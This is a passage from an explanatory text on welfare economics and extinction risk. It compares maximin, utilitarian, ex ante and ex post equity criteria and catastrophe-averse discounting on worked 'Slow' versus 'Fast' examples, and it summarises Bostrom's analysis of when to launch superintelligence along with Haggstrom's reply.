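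The leximin version compares histories of different lengths by adding positions at the critical level to the shorter one until the lengths match. With a critical level of 8, (10, 12) becomes (10, 12, 8), which ranks above (10, 12, 5) but below (10, 12, 9). So the planner prefers to add a third generation if its members would live at a level above 8, even if they would be the poorest in history.

This principle still leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 8, (100, 100) is treated as (100, 100, 8) when compared with (9, 9, 9). Its lowest level is then below 9, so (9, 9, 9) ranks higher. One additional generation just above the critical level outweighs the loss of almost everything the others had. Raising the critical level makes this less repugnant, because the additional lives have to be better, but it also makes extinction more acceptable. With a critical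 level of 8, the extinction branch has a minimum of 8, which is worse than the 10 under Slow. With a critical level of 11, the minimum is 11, and certain extinction ranks above Slow again.

### An observer who does not know the last date

In *Intergenerational Justice When Future Worlds are Uncertain* (2010), Roemer, Silvestre and Llavador imagine an ethical observer who knows that humanity may go extinct at each date, with a probability that no policy can change. The observer assigns a value to each possible history and maximises the expected value. Utilitarian and Rawlsian observers value histories differently, and a third observer corrects the Rawlsian value for population size.

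Roemer and colleagues first considered an economy that produces nothing and consumes a fixed stock, as in Gale's cake example. In this economy, the utilitarian and Rawlsian observers recommend the same division. This is surprising because Rawlsians usually reject making later generations poorer.

A constant hazard shows how the agreement can arise. Let h be the chance that each generation is the last, and suppose that the Rawlsian observer values a history by the lowest level among the generations that lived. The chance that history lasts exactly T generations is h(1 − h)^(T−1), so the expected Rawlsian value is

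hu₁ + h(1 − h) × min(u₁, u₂) + h(1 − h)² × min(u₁, u₂, u₃) + …

If welfare never rises from one generation to the next, the last generation is always the worst off or tied for worst. Each minimum can then be replaced by the last level, which gives

h × [u₁ + (1 − h)u₂ + (1 − h)²u₃ + …]

The sum in brackets is the expected utilitarian total. If welfare rises at some point, the Rawlsian value is lower than h times that total. The utilitarian's best division of a cake gives later generations less, so no other division has a higher Rawlsian value. The Rawlsian observer accepts poor later generations because they lower the minimum only in histories that last long enough to include them.

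The two observers generally disagree in an economy with education and capital, where people can make their successors richer. Roemer and colleagues found that if the economy is productive enough for the utilitarian's expected total to be infinite, the observer who corrects for population size should plan as if humanity were certain to survive.

An example suggests why. Suppose that the size-corrected value is the minimum multiplied by the number of generations that lived, that whatever a generation leaves unused grows by 2% before the next one inherits it, and that welfare is proportional to consumption. With a hazard of 1% per generation, the utilitarian total is infinite. If consumption starts at the highest level that can last for ever, giving the first generation one more unit would take 0.02 units from every later generation. That unit raises the minimum only if the first generation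 is also the last, so the expected gain is 0.01. Otherwise the minimum falls by 0.02, and histories last about 100 generations on average, so the expected loss is about 2. The observer therefore keeps consumption constant, as a maximin planner would if there were no danger.

This result is about how to share resources under a given danger, not about choices such as Fast that create one. An observer who looked only at the minimum among those who lived would never give up anything to prevent extinction. The size correction gives a reason to, since ten generations at 20 have a value of 200 and eleven have a value of 220. But the correction does not always favour survival. The history (10, 12) has a value of 2 × 10, or 20, while (10, 12, 5) has a value of 3 × 5, or 15. Adding the third generation would be an improvement only if its level were at least 6.7.

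The table applies the different treatments of missing generations to the same cases. All the results are illustrative calculations.

| Treatment of missing generations | Value of the extinction branch | (10, 12) or (10, 12, 5) | Slow or certain extinction after 12 | Histories that all end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count at 0 | 0 | (10, 12, 5) | Slow | Tied unless someone lives below 0 |
| Leave out | 12 | (10, 12) | Extinction | Higher minimum ranks first |
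| Count at a critical level of 8 | 8 | (10, 12) | Slow | Tied if everyone lives above 8 |
| Leave out, but multiply the minimum by the number of generations | 12 | (10, 12) | Slow | Length and minimum both matter |

The table covers outcomes one at a time. To rank Fast as a whole, a planner must also combine the extinction outcome with the more likely outcome in which humanity survives.

### Adding people to an endless population

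If humanity's future has no end, impartial treatment can make additional lives worthless. Asheim and colleagues argue that when different policies lead to different people, nothing connects the fortieth person in one history with the fortieth in another. They therefore require infinite anonymity, so that every rearrangement is equally good, and combine it with four conditions:

- More welfare never makes a population worse.
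- The ranking is continuous in the sup norm.
- A transfer from a richer to a poorer person is acceptable if the richer person's loss is small enough.
- If adding one person at some level is acceptable, so is adding infinitely many at that level.

Under these conditions, adding people to an infinite population never makes it better, however good their lives are.

The proof resembles Hilbert's hotel, a full hotel with infinitely many rooms that can take another guest if every guest moves to the next room. Suppose that infinitely many people live at welfare level 20 and infinitely many at 21. Adding one more person at 20 changes nothing, because the enlarged population is a rearrangement of the original. For the same reason, raising one person from 20 to 21 changes nothing.

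If one person rises slightly above 21 while another falls from 21 to 20, and the rise is small enough, the condition on transfers implies that this exchange is no improvement. Lifting the second person back to 21 adds no value, as before, so the first person's gain was worth nothing. Repeating these steps shows that a rise of any size is worthless. Adding someone at 100 is equivalent to adding someone at 20 and then raising them to 100, so the addition is worthless too. The continuity condition extends the argument to populations in which nearly everyone lives at about the same level.

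Under maximin, adding a person makes an infinite population worse if their welfare is below everyone else's. Asheim and colleagues conclude that climate policy should avoid future lives with low welfare, and that creating more lives with high welfare has no social value.

The theorem compares only infinite populations, whereas extinction replaces an infinite population with a finite one, so the theorem does not show that extinction is harmless. It also gives people who value additional good lives a reason to reject one of its conditions, most plausibly infinite anonymity. Asheim and colleagues accept this response when every generation has a fixed size, but they consider it weaker when the size of generations depends on policy, because positions in the two histories then have no natural match.

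### How much to pay against extinction

Most economic work on extinction gives the poor less than absolute priority. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, studied climate policies that reduce both present consumption and the chance of extinction. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, give the full model in an earlier version. They do not discount for time, and they value a history by

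N^k × average of [u(c) − u(c̄)]

Here N is the number of people who ever live, c is consumption per person, and c̄ is a consumption threshold. The size weight k sets how much a larger population matters. With k = 0, only average welfare counts, so survival is valuable only if later people raise the average. With k = 1, the formula gives a total and the threshold acts as a critical level, so adding someone who consumes exactly c̄ changes nothing. Inequality aversion, η, is the curvature of u, written γ in Jones's models.

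Méjean and colleagues compared continued emissions with policies that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. In their model, humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% at up to 1°C of warming, and each further degree adds a fixed amount. Even very small additions to the risk affected the choice of policy. With η = 1.5, the best policies were as follows:

| Additional yearly risk per degree | Best policy |
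|---|---|
| None | 3°C for every size weight |
| One in ten million | 2°C if the size weight is at least 0.9, otherwise 3°C |
| One in a million | 2°C if the size weight is at least 0.4, otherwise 3°C |
| One in 100,000 or more | 2°C for every size weight |

Tiny risks matter this much because the model adds up welfare over about 10,000 years. A shorter period would leave out much of the welfare that a safer policy protects. The starting risk of 0.1% is a weak point, because Méjean and colleagues took it from an earlier climate review and concede that there is little evidence for it. It is also far above the estimate of natural extinction risk quoted in the first section.

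In this model, stronger inequality aversion usually weakens the case for caution. Later generations are richer, so a planner who cares more about inequality is less willing to have the poorer present generation sacrifice for them. Méjean and colleagues explain that the net effect can still go either way, because greater inequality aversion reduces both the welfare lost through present sacrifice and the welfare gained by preventing extinction.

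Applying their formula to invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose the threshold is 1, the present generation consumes 2, and a single later generation of equal size would consume 10. The present generation can give up 10% of its consumption to raise the probability that the later generation exists. With k = 1, the sacrifice is worthwhile if it raises that probability by at least the following amounts.

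| Inequality aversion η | Smallest worthwhile increase in probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 percentage points |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 |

At first, stronger inequality aversion makes the later generation's wealth count for less, so a larger benefit is needed to justify the present generation's sacrifice. At higher values, the threshold determines the result, because the formula treats people who never exist as if they consumed 1, which is less than the present generation has even after its sacrifice. This makes them the worst off, so a very inequality-averse planner gives them priority. As η grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin with a critical level, just as Arrow's transformed utilities approach ordinary maximin.

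The result depends heavily on the threshold. If it were 3 instead of 1, the present generation would be worse off than the missing one. The smallest worthwhile increase would then be 24 percentage points with η = 2, and with η = 5 even certain survival would not justify the sacrifice.

### Counting only people who already exist

Some views exclude future generations from the calculation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examined when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities if the only goal is to benefit people now alive. He compared the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone alive will die anyway without a radical change in medicine.

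The simplest version compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom assumed that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

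This holds for any x below 97%. The threshold is that high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If people could expect only 60 years after a launch, it would be 33%.

A catastrophe would kill the people whose interests count, as in Jones's models but not in the worked example. They therefore have a reason to wait while researchers make the technology safer.

Bostrom then let safety work reduce the danger by a constant percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which the danger falls, the best moment to launch is when the remaining danger reaches

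(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The danger at launch can be higher when people are dying faster. Suppose, in this formula, that the initial danger is 50% and falls by 10% a year. People with different life expectancies would then prefer different launch dates if they considered only their own expected years of life.

| Remaining life without AI | Acceptable danger at launch | Preferred wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | None |
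| 5 years | 65% | None |
| 40 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 years | 13% | 12.7 years |

Priority for the worse off shortens the delay in Bostrom's analysis partly because the old and the sick cannot wait for a safer launch. He adds that people with poor lives have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. If maximin covers only existing people, and the worst off are those closest to death, it can support launching almost immediately. The argument about missing generations was meant to support the opposite conclusion.

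The conclusion also depends on how one judges who is worse off. Bostrom considered giving priority to people with few years left or to people with short total lifespans, and both priorities tend to favour an earlier launch. He also discussed a view on which about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. On this view, young people would have more to lose and old people less to gain, so the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejected it because people now find extreme old age unattractive mainly due to illness and decline, which the technology would remove.

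In Bostrom's model, discounting later years of life favours waiting if the launch only makes life longer, but can favour an earlier launch if life also becomes much better. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

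Bostrom says he leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. He also acknowledges that his analysis assumes a planner can choose the launch date, although a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent. He says that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, that these limits do not excuse the paper. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. He also objects that the paper ignores consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

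Haggstrom's objection about preferences is more damaging to the model itself, because a view that counts only existing people can still count what they want for their descendants. Bostrom considered people's concern only for others now alive, and concluded that older people's concern for their grandchildren and younger people's concern for their grandparents would roughly cancel. Haggstrom replies that he also cares about future generations, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

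Under Bostrom's 3% yearly discount rate, 40 years of remaining life without AI are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth about 33. By a rough calculation, discounting alone lowers the acceptable risk of an immediate launch, compared with never launching, from 97% to 44%. If people also value the survival of later generations as much as their own remaining life without AI, the acceptable risk falls to 28%. If they give no weight to later generations but life after a launch is twice as good, it would be 72%.

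## Equity before and after the risk is resolved

When a path is risky, as Fast is, a planner who dislikes inequality between generations can measure that inequality before or after the risk is resolved. Measuring it ex ante means comparing each generation's expected welfare before anyone knows the outcome. Measuring it ex post means comparing generations within each possible outcome and then averaging over the outcomes. Two planners who use maximin can rank Slow and Fast differently because one measures ex ante and the other ex post.

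### One prize and two people

Suppose a planner can give a prize worth 4 units of welfare to Ann, give it to Bob, or flip a fair coin to decide who gets it. The arrangements below follow examples in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009), a working paper published in a journal the next year.

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the prize | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
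| Coin toss for the prize | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 | 2 each |
| Shared fate | 4 each | 0 each | 2 each |
| Equal shares | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |

An ex ante egalitarian ranks the first arrangement last and the other three equally. An ex post egalitarian ranks the first two equally, since both leave one person at 4 and the other at 0, and ranks the last two higher.

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better than giving Ann the prize outright, because it gives Bob a fair chance. This conflicts with expected-utility reasoning about society as a whole, which implies that if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to win, the coin toss is exactly as good as either outcome.

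The coin toss, however, is certain to leave somebody with nothing. According to *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk* (Piacquadio 2017), John Broome and Marc Fleurbaey therefore favour a shared fate over a coin toss for one prize. Fleurbaey adds that Ann and Bob may be indifferent between the toss and equal shares, but only because neither knows who will lose. Anyone who knew how the coin would land would know that the loser would be better off with equal shares.

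The two views can contradict each other. If the equal shares are lowered from 2 to 1.5 each, the toss is better ex ante, because both people expect 2, but worse ex post under maximin, because one of them is sure to end up with 0. Some economists have proposed a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post criterion. Fleurbaey objects that this combines the drawbacks of both.

Broome suggested that a fair chance could be part of a person's welfare, so that losing a fair toss is less bad than being passed over. Diamond's preference for the toss would then be compatible with judging by outcomes. Fleurbaey accepts the idea but leaves the details to future research. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) return to the problem in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*. The idea seems unlikely to help with extinction, since a generation that never exists can't benefit from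 having had a chance.

### Why a sum avoids the choice

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that explains the conflict. He assumed that society ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and that a prospect is better if it gives everyone higher expected welfare (the Pareto principle). Together these assumptions require society to maximise a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, however unequally those utilities are distributed. Egalitarians therefore have to weaken one of the assumptions. Ex ante egalitarians give up the first, and ex post egalitarians give up part of the second.

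A weighted sum is the same whether the planner averages over outcomes first or adds up generations first. With a pure rate of time preference of 2% a year, for example, Fast is worth 36.3 if humanity survives and 12 if it does not, so its expected value is 33.9. Adding up each generation's discounted expected welfare also gives 33.9, compared with 29.9 for Slow. The earlier results for discounted utilitarianism therefore hold on both views of equity. These figures, like the others for Slow and Fast, are illustrative.

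### What each kind of equity costs

Ex ante equity can favour a policy that is certain to turn out badly. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people in the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than without the change. But if everybody has an equal chance of gaining or losing, nobody's expected welfare has to fall, and an ex ante egalitarian would regard the change as harmless.

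Critics also say that ex ante equity is inconsistent over time. Once the coin has landed and Ann has won, Bob no longer has a chance, so the same reasoning seems to call for another toss. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that the planner can take the past into account, and that no second toss is needed because Bob has already had his chance.

Ex post equity has a different problem, because the usual way of building in aversion to inequality also makes the planner too averse to risk. The planner transforms each person's welfare so that additional units count for less at higher levels, adds up the results within each outcome, and averages over outcomes. If the planner uses square roots, an even chance that both people get 4 or both get 0 has an average value of 1 per person, the same as a certain welfare of 1. The planner would therefore prefer to give both people 1.5 for certain, although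 the gamble gives each of them an expected 2 and creates no inequality.

Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each outcome back into ordinary welfare before averaging. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. With square roots, the outcome (4, 0) is equivalent to 1 each, since the average of 2 and 0 is 1, and 1 squared is 1. The coin toss is therefore worth 1, while the shared fate and the equal shares are both worth 2. Fleurbaey showed that any continuous criterion must average equivalents in this way if it satisfies three conditions:

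- A prospect that is at least as good as another in every outcome is at least as good overall.
- When people all share the same risk, higher expected welfare for everyone is better.
- When there is no risk, higher welfare for everyone is better.

But under such a criterion, the verdict on a decision can depend on people the decision does not affect. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 2, and Ann can exchange hers for an even chance of 4 or 0. By the square-root formula, the equivalent is 2.91 if she wins and 0.5 if she loses, for an average of 1.71. The gamble therefore counts as a loss, although Ann's expected welfare is still 2 and nothing happens to Bob.

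A planner might try to fix this by ignoring anyone who is unaffected and faces no risk, but Fleurbaey proved that this leads back to a weighted sum. Suppose Ann's gamble pays 4.01 or 0.01, an average of slightly more than 2. A planner who ignores Bob prefers this gamble to 2 each. The planner also prefers 2 each to a shared gamble that gives both people 2.99 or 0.99, an average of 1.99, and so must prefer Ann's gamble to the shared one. But the shared gamble leads to (2.99, 2.99) instead of (4.01, 2) on heads, and to (0.99, 0.99) instead of (0.01, 2) on tails. The square-root formula ranks the equal distribution higher both times, so preferring Ann's gamble violates the first of the three conditions. However weak the aversion to inequality, small enough changes to the payoffs produce the same contradiction.

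When the choice is between policies for the future, the unaffected people are past generations. If the planner leaves them out, each generation drops out of the calculation when it dies, and the ranking of the same plans may change. Fleurbaey considers this a serious failure of rationality.

### Three maximin readings of Slow and Fast

Let p be the extinction risk under Fast. A generation that never exists still scores 0, although the previous section showed that this score is disputed. Maximin has at least three versions for risky choices.

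| Version of maximin | Slow | Fast | Fast at 10% risk | Fast ranks higher when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected welfare (ex ante) | 10 | The lower of 12 and 20(1 − p) | 12 | p is below 50% |
| Expected minimum (ex post) | 10 | 12(1 − p) | 10.8 | p is below one in six |
| Worst possible outcome | 10 | 0 at any positive risk | 0 | p is zero |

Under the ex ante version, extinction risk makes no difference until it exceeds 40%, because the present generation expects 12 and later generations expect at least that much up to that point. Under discounted utilitarianism with a pure discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is only 38.3%.

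This version can also recommend a needless risk of extinction. Suppose Fast would certainly end humanity after the present generation. Slow would be better than Fast, but a lottery with a one-in-seven chance of Fast, and otherwise Slow, would be better than both. The present generation's expected welfare would be 10.3 instead of 10. The second generation's would also be 10.3, because it would have a six-in-seven chance of existing with a welfare of 12, and later generations' would be 17.1. The lottery raises the lowest expected welfare, even though it can only lead to Slow or something much worse. If it selected Slow, a planner who started again would want another lottery, and repeating this would eventually end in extinction. Epstein and Segal's reply prevents the repetition but still allows the first lottery.

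The expected minimum never ranks such a lottery above both of the paths it mixes, because the lottery's value lies between theirs. It is also the first step of ex post leximin, a criterion that Fleurbaey derived from axioms. Ex post leximin compares the expected welfare of whoever turns out to be worst off, then of the second worst off, and so on.

However, the one-in-six threshold depends on leaving out past generations. If some past generation lived at 5, the minimum under Slow is 5, while under Fast it is 5 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not. Ex post maximin therefore ranks Slow higher at any positive extinction risk. Most past generations were probably poorer than the present one, so this result would hold for a planner who included them. Under ex ante leximin, the past generation's 5 is the minimum on both paths, so the ranking depends on the next-worst-off generation, which restores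 the 50% threshold.

Judging each path by its worst possible outcome ignores probabilities. It ranks a certain 10 for everyone above a prospect in which everyone gets 100, except for a one-in-a-million chance that they all get 9. It also ranks the two paths equally once Slow carries any extinction risk, because both then have a worst outcome of 0. If the danger never ends on either path, the other two versions also give both paths a value of 0.

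### A fate that all later generations share

Extinction removes every later generation at once. If each of the ten generations after the present one instead faced an independent 10% chance of living at 0 rather than 20, its expected welfare would be 18, the same as under the usual 10% extinction risk.

| | One shared danger | Ten separate dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one generation gets 0 | 10% | 65% |
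| Chance that all ten get 0 | 10% | One in ten billion |
| Expected minimum | 10.8 | 4.2 |

An ex post egalitarian prefers the shared danger because it usually leaves no generation worse off than the others. A planner who wants above all to avoid catastrophe prefers the separate dangers because they almost never destroy everything. The two also disagree about the cases that Jones compared, the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everybody dies. The egalitarian considers the certain deaths worse, while the catastrophe-averse planner considers the chance that everybody dies worse.

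Fleurbaey doubts that catastrophes deserve special aversion. He cites the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, who pointed out that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some people, which conflicts with sharing risk fairly. He also suggests that the intuition comes from a worry that a disaster for one generation would threaten the existence of later ones. He thinks this worry has no place in his model because the model already includes everyone who will ever live. This reply is reasonable for a fixed population, but Fast puts the existence of later generations at risk.

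The egalitarian case for a shared fate is also weaker in the worked example, because the present generation does not share the fate of later ones. It lives at 12 whatever happens, so when missing generations count at 0, extinction makes the present and the future very unequal.

### Discounting that comes from fear of catastrophe

In 2008, Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber derived a social welfare function that treats all generations equally but lets a planner be averse to catastrophe. They found that this aversion can lead to substantial discounting even when the probability of extinction is infinitesimal.

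A simple formula illustrates how this can happen. Let S be the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, and value each possible history at

1 − e^(−kS)

where k measures the aversion to catastrophe. The formula depends only on the total, so it gives no generation priority because of its date. But an additional unit of welfare is worth less when the total is already large. If everybody lives at 20 and k is 0.03, each additional generation that lives reduces the value of an additional unit by about 45%.

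A gain for the first generation occurs in every possible history, including those that end early, when the planner values it most. A gain for the tenth generation occurs only in histories that last at least ten generations, when the total is already high. With a constant hazard of h per generation, each generation's weight relative to the one before is

(1 − h) × e^(−20k)

For k = 0.03, this approaches 0.549 as the hazard approaches zero, which corresponds to a pure rate of 2% a year. The discounting remains because the probability of every finite history contains the factor h. Dividing the hazard by ten also divides the weights of all nearby generations by roughly ten, so their ratios hardly change. The planner becomes almost indifferent to small gains at any date, but its remaining concern is for histories that end early.

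Bommier and Zuber's finding might suggest that a catastrophe-averse planner would choose Fast, as a discounted utilitarian does when discounting at 2% a year. The same formula can test this by making the risk depend on the path chosen. The table shows the highest additional extinction risk each planner would accept to choose Fast, assuming that Slow and Fast share a background hazard in every generation.

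| Background hazard per generation | Catastrophe-averse planner (k = 0.03) | Undiscounted expected total | Discounting at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 26.3% |
| 1% | 0.49% | 0.50% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 30.5% |

The discounting does not carry over to choices that affect extinction itself, where the catastrophe-averse planner behaves almost exactly like an undiscounted utilitarian. Bringing the benefits of AI forward by a generation matters mainly in histories that end early, which are rare when the background hazard is low. Extinction after the present generation, however, turns almost every long history into a short one. The same aversion to catastrophe that makes the planner discount small gains at 2% a year therefore makes a large extinction risk unacceptable. An economist who used the observed 2% rate to evaluate Fast would conclude that this planner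 accepts a risk of about one in four, when the true figure could be one in two thousand.

### Discount rates when the size of the population is uncertain

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, apply averaged equivalents to populations of uncertain size. They assume the total population over all time is finite. For each possible history, the planner converts the equally distributed equivalent into a value, using a rule that depends on how many people ever live, and then averages these values over the possible histories. Unlike discounted utilitarianism, this method separates aversion to risk, which comes from individuals' own utility, from aversion to inequality between individuals.

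The usual consumption discount rate, r = ρ + γg, then needs three further terms. One depends on population size, one on how badly off the people concerned are compared with others, and one on how these factors vary together across possible outcomes.

The population term usually raises the discount rate. Under the versions that Fleurbaey and Zuber favour, one person's gain counts for less when more people live over all of history. Later generations exist only in long histories, so on average they belong to larger total populations. In an extreme version, the equivalent alone determines the value, so when everyone is equally well off, a gain for one person counts in inverse proportion to the total population. As an illustration, suppose all generations are the same size and each has a 0.1% chance of being the last. The second generation then gets about 86% of the weight of the first, and the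 tenth gets about 59%, even though the tenth has a 99.1% chance of existing.

This resembles the effect of catastrophe aversion, since gains count for more in short histories. It also has the same limit, because it does not assign a value to a policy that changes the survival probabilities.

The other two terms can raise or lower the rate. Fleurbaey and Zuber find that these terms may reverse the conclusion of Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Weitzman showed that when extreme climate disasters are likely enough, maximizing expected discounted utility can require almost unlimited sacrifice today. As consumption in a disaster approaches zero, the value of an additional unit of consumption can rise so quickly that its expected value is infinite, even though the disaster is improbable.

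### Comparing each generation with a fair claim

Piacquadio tries to reflect both kinds of equity by first asking what an egalitarian society would give each generation under the circumstances. He calls this allocation the reference. It must waste nothing, and each generation's consumption must be as desirable as the lottery over consumption that later generations face.

Suppose the present generation has 100 units to divide between consumption and saving, and each unit saved is equally likely to become 2 units or 0.5. If society evaluates lotteries by the average logarithm of consumption, the reference gives the present generation 50 and the next a lottery between 100 and 25, which is exactly as desirable as a certain 50.

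Departures from the reference can be unfair in two ways. If the present generation consumed 40, the next would get 120 or 30, more than its reference amount in both cases. This is ex ante inequality at the expense of the present generation. If the present generation consumed 50 but the next got 110 or 15, expected consumption would match the reference, but the gap between the good and bad outcomes would be wider. This is ex post inequality. The criterion has a separate parameter for aversion to each kind of inequality.

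The discount factor is the probability that the next generation exists, multiplied by the ratio of its expected consumption at the reference to the present generation's. In the example, expected consumption is 62.5 for the next generation and 50 for the present one, a ratio of 1.25. With a 90% chance of survival, the discount factor is 1.125, so the next generation gets more weight than the present one. Extinction risk lowers that weight, but in this case the compensation for the next generation's uncertain prospects raises it by more.

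The reference also limits the sacrifice made for a possible disaster. A generation that suffers bad luck has a smaller claim, because providing for it takes more resources. In an earlier version, *Fair Intergenerational Utilitarianism* (Piacquadio 2014), unlimited aversion to both kinds of inequality leads to a form of maximin applied to the ratio of consumption to the reference. A generation that gets 25 when its reference amount is 25 would count as better off than one that gets 40 when its reference amount is 50. People who think the first generation needs more help will reject this.

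The combination is therefore only partial. Piacquadio accepts that the full ex ante and ex post principles are inconsistent, and that his criterion can rank the same plans differently at different dates. He answers that a society can anticipate its later decisions and plan around them. The larger limitation for choices like Fast is that his model takes the extinction probability as given and removes the extinction branch before comparing consumption. A missing generation lowers a weight in the sum, but the model never counts that generation as suffering from inequality.

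### One dilemma and many verdicts

*A thought experiment on sustainable management of the Earth system* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) applies many of these criteria to a deliberately simple choice. A tribe on a remote island lives on the fruit of one large tree. Any storm might destroy the tree and leave all later generations with only grass to eat. The tribe could instead build a boat from the trunk and sail to a rich country, but the journey would last a generation, which would suffer badly. Life with the tree or in the new country has a welfare of 1, and life on grass or on the boat has a welfare of 0.

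| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Maximin | No ranking, because some generation gets 0 either way |
| Overtaking and the long-run average | Leave now |
| Discounted utilitarianism | Leave now if the discount factor is high enough, otherwise stay |
| Chichilnisky's criterion | Leave now at some lower discount factors too |
| Inequality aversion, ex post | Can favour leaving after a few generations |
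| Inequality aversion, ex ante | Can favour a lottery in each generation |

Leaving resembles Slow because one generation gives something up so that all later ones are safe. In an illustrative calculation with 30-year generations, if the chance of losing the tree is 10% per generation, a discounted utilitarian leaves when the pure rate is below about 1.1% a year. If the chance is 1%, the rate must be below about 0.33%.

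The two egalitarian verdicts correspond to the two kinds of equity. When Heitzig and colleagues measured inequality within each outcome, using a 1.5% risk per generation, the best plan was to wait five generations before leaving. But later generations would also want to wait, as with the postponed investment under Chichilnisky's criterion, so the tribe might never leave. When they measured inequality in expected welfare instead, the best plan was for each generation to stay with a probability between 79% and 100%. This applies Diamond's coin toss to generations, because no generation is certain to be the one that suffers on the boat.

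The answer can also depend on what each generation expects from its successors. For some values, Heitzig and colleagues found an equilibrium in which even-numbered generations stay and odd-numbered ones leave, another with the roles reversed, and a third in which every generation stays with about 84% probability. The first generation cannot determine from rationality alone which of these to expect.

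Heitzig and colleagues had expected most schools of thought to give a fairly clear answer. Two practising Buddhists told one of the researchers that the Buddhist position was obvious, but they argued for opposite choices. Across the frameworks, concern for the distant future and aversion to risk generally favoured leaving, while a strong preference for equality between generations tended to favour staying.

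Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the example. Maximin produces a tie only because a generation on the boat fares exactly as badly as one that lives on grass. If life on the boat had a welfare of 0.5, all three versions of maximin would favour leaving, since the tribe is otherwise certain to lose the tree eventually. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that finer welfare levels might break some ties, but kept the scale simple to focus on the basic choice. The two egalitarian verdicts would be harder to reconcile, because one rests on penalising the inequality the journey creates and the other on penalising the decision in advance about who must make it.

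## Criteria that protect poorer future generations

A planner can accept ordinary discounting when later generations will be richer but object to it when they will be poorer. Suppose the present generation has 20 units and every later generation has 5. By giving up 5 units, the present generation could raise every later one to 6. At a pure rate of time preference of 2% a year, a discounted utilitarian values this permanent gain at only 1.2 units and so rejects the sacrifice, even though it would have left the present generation far richer than every later one.

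### Hammond Equity for the Future

In their paper on recursive social welfare functions, Asheim and colleagues propose a condition, Hammond Equity for the Future, that excludes this verdict. It applies when a sacrifice by the present generation gives all later generations the same gain. If the present generation is still better off than later generations after the sacrifice, the new stream cannot be worse than the old one. In the example, (15, 6, 6, …) must be at least as good as (20, 5, 5, …).

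The condition is weak, because the usual principles of equity already imply it. The sacrifice can be split into five one-unit transfers, each to a different later generation. Every transfer goes from a richer generation to a poorer one and leaves the giver still richer than the recipient, so an egalitarian approves of all five. The result is (15, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, …), and raising the remaining generations from 5 to 6 harms nobody. An undiscounted utilitarian reaches the same conclusion because the total gain has no limit.

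This agreement disappears when the future is richer. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, point out that a sacrifice may still raise total welfare, but it also widens the gap between generations. They therefore consider it reasonable to trade the present off against a richer future but not a poorer one.

### Adding the condition to Koopmans's framework

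Under Koopmans's postulates, the value of a stream of welfare across generations depends only on the present generation's welfare and the value of the stream that follows. Asheim and colleagues keep this recursive form and add a condition called Hammond Equity for the Future. With that condition, the present generation's welfare affects the stream's value only when the future is better off than the present.

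If the present generation in the stream (20, 10, 10, …) gives up almost 10 units to raise every later generation by a tiny amount ε, the result is (10 + 2ε, 10 + ε, 10 + ε, …). The present generation is still slightly better off than the later ones, so the new stream is at least as good as the old one. As ε shrinks, the new stream approaches (10, 10, 10, …), and by continuity that stream is also at least as good as (20, 10, 10, …). If additional welfare never makes a stream worse, the two must be equally good, so the present generation's 10 extra units have no value.

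Postulate 3′a, under which the ranking of two streams that differ only in their first two generations does not depend on later ones, must be dropped. Postulate 3a, the weaker condition on the present, holds only in part. Levels of 12 and 15 for the first generation are equally good when every later generation has a level of 10, but 15 is better when every later generation has a level of 20. Stationarity still holds, because a better future always makes the whole stream better, whatever the present generation's level.

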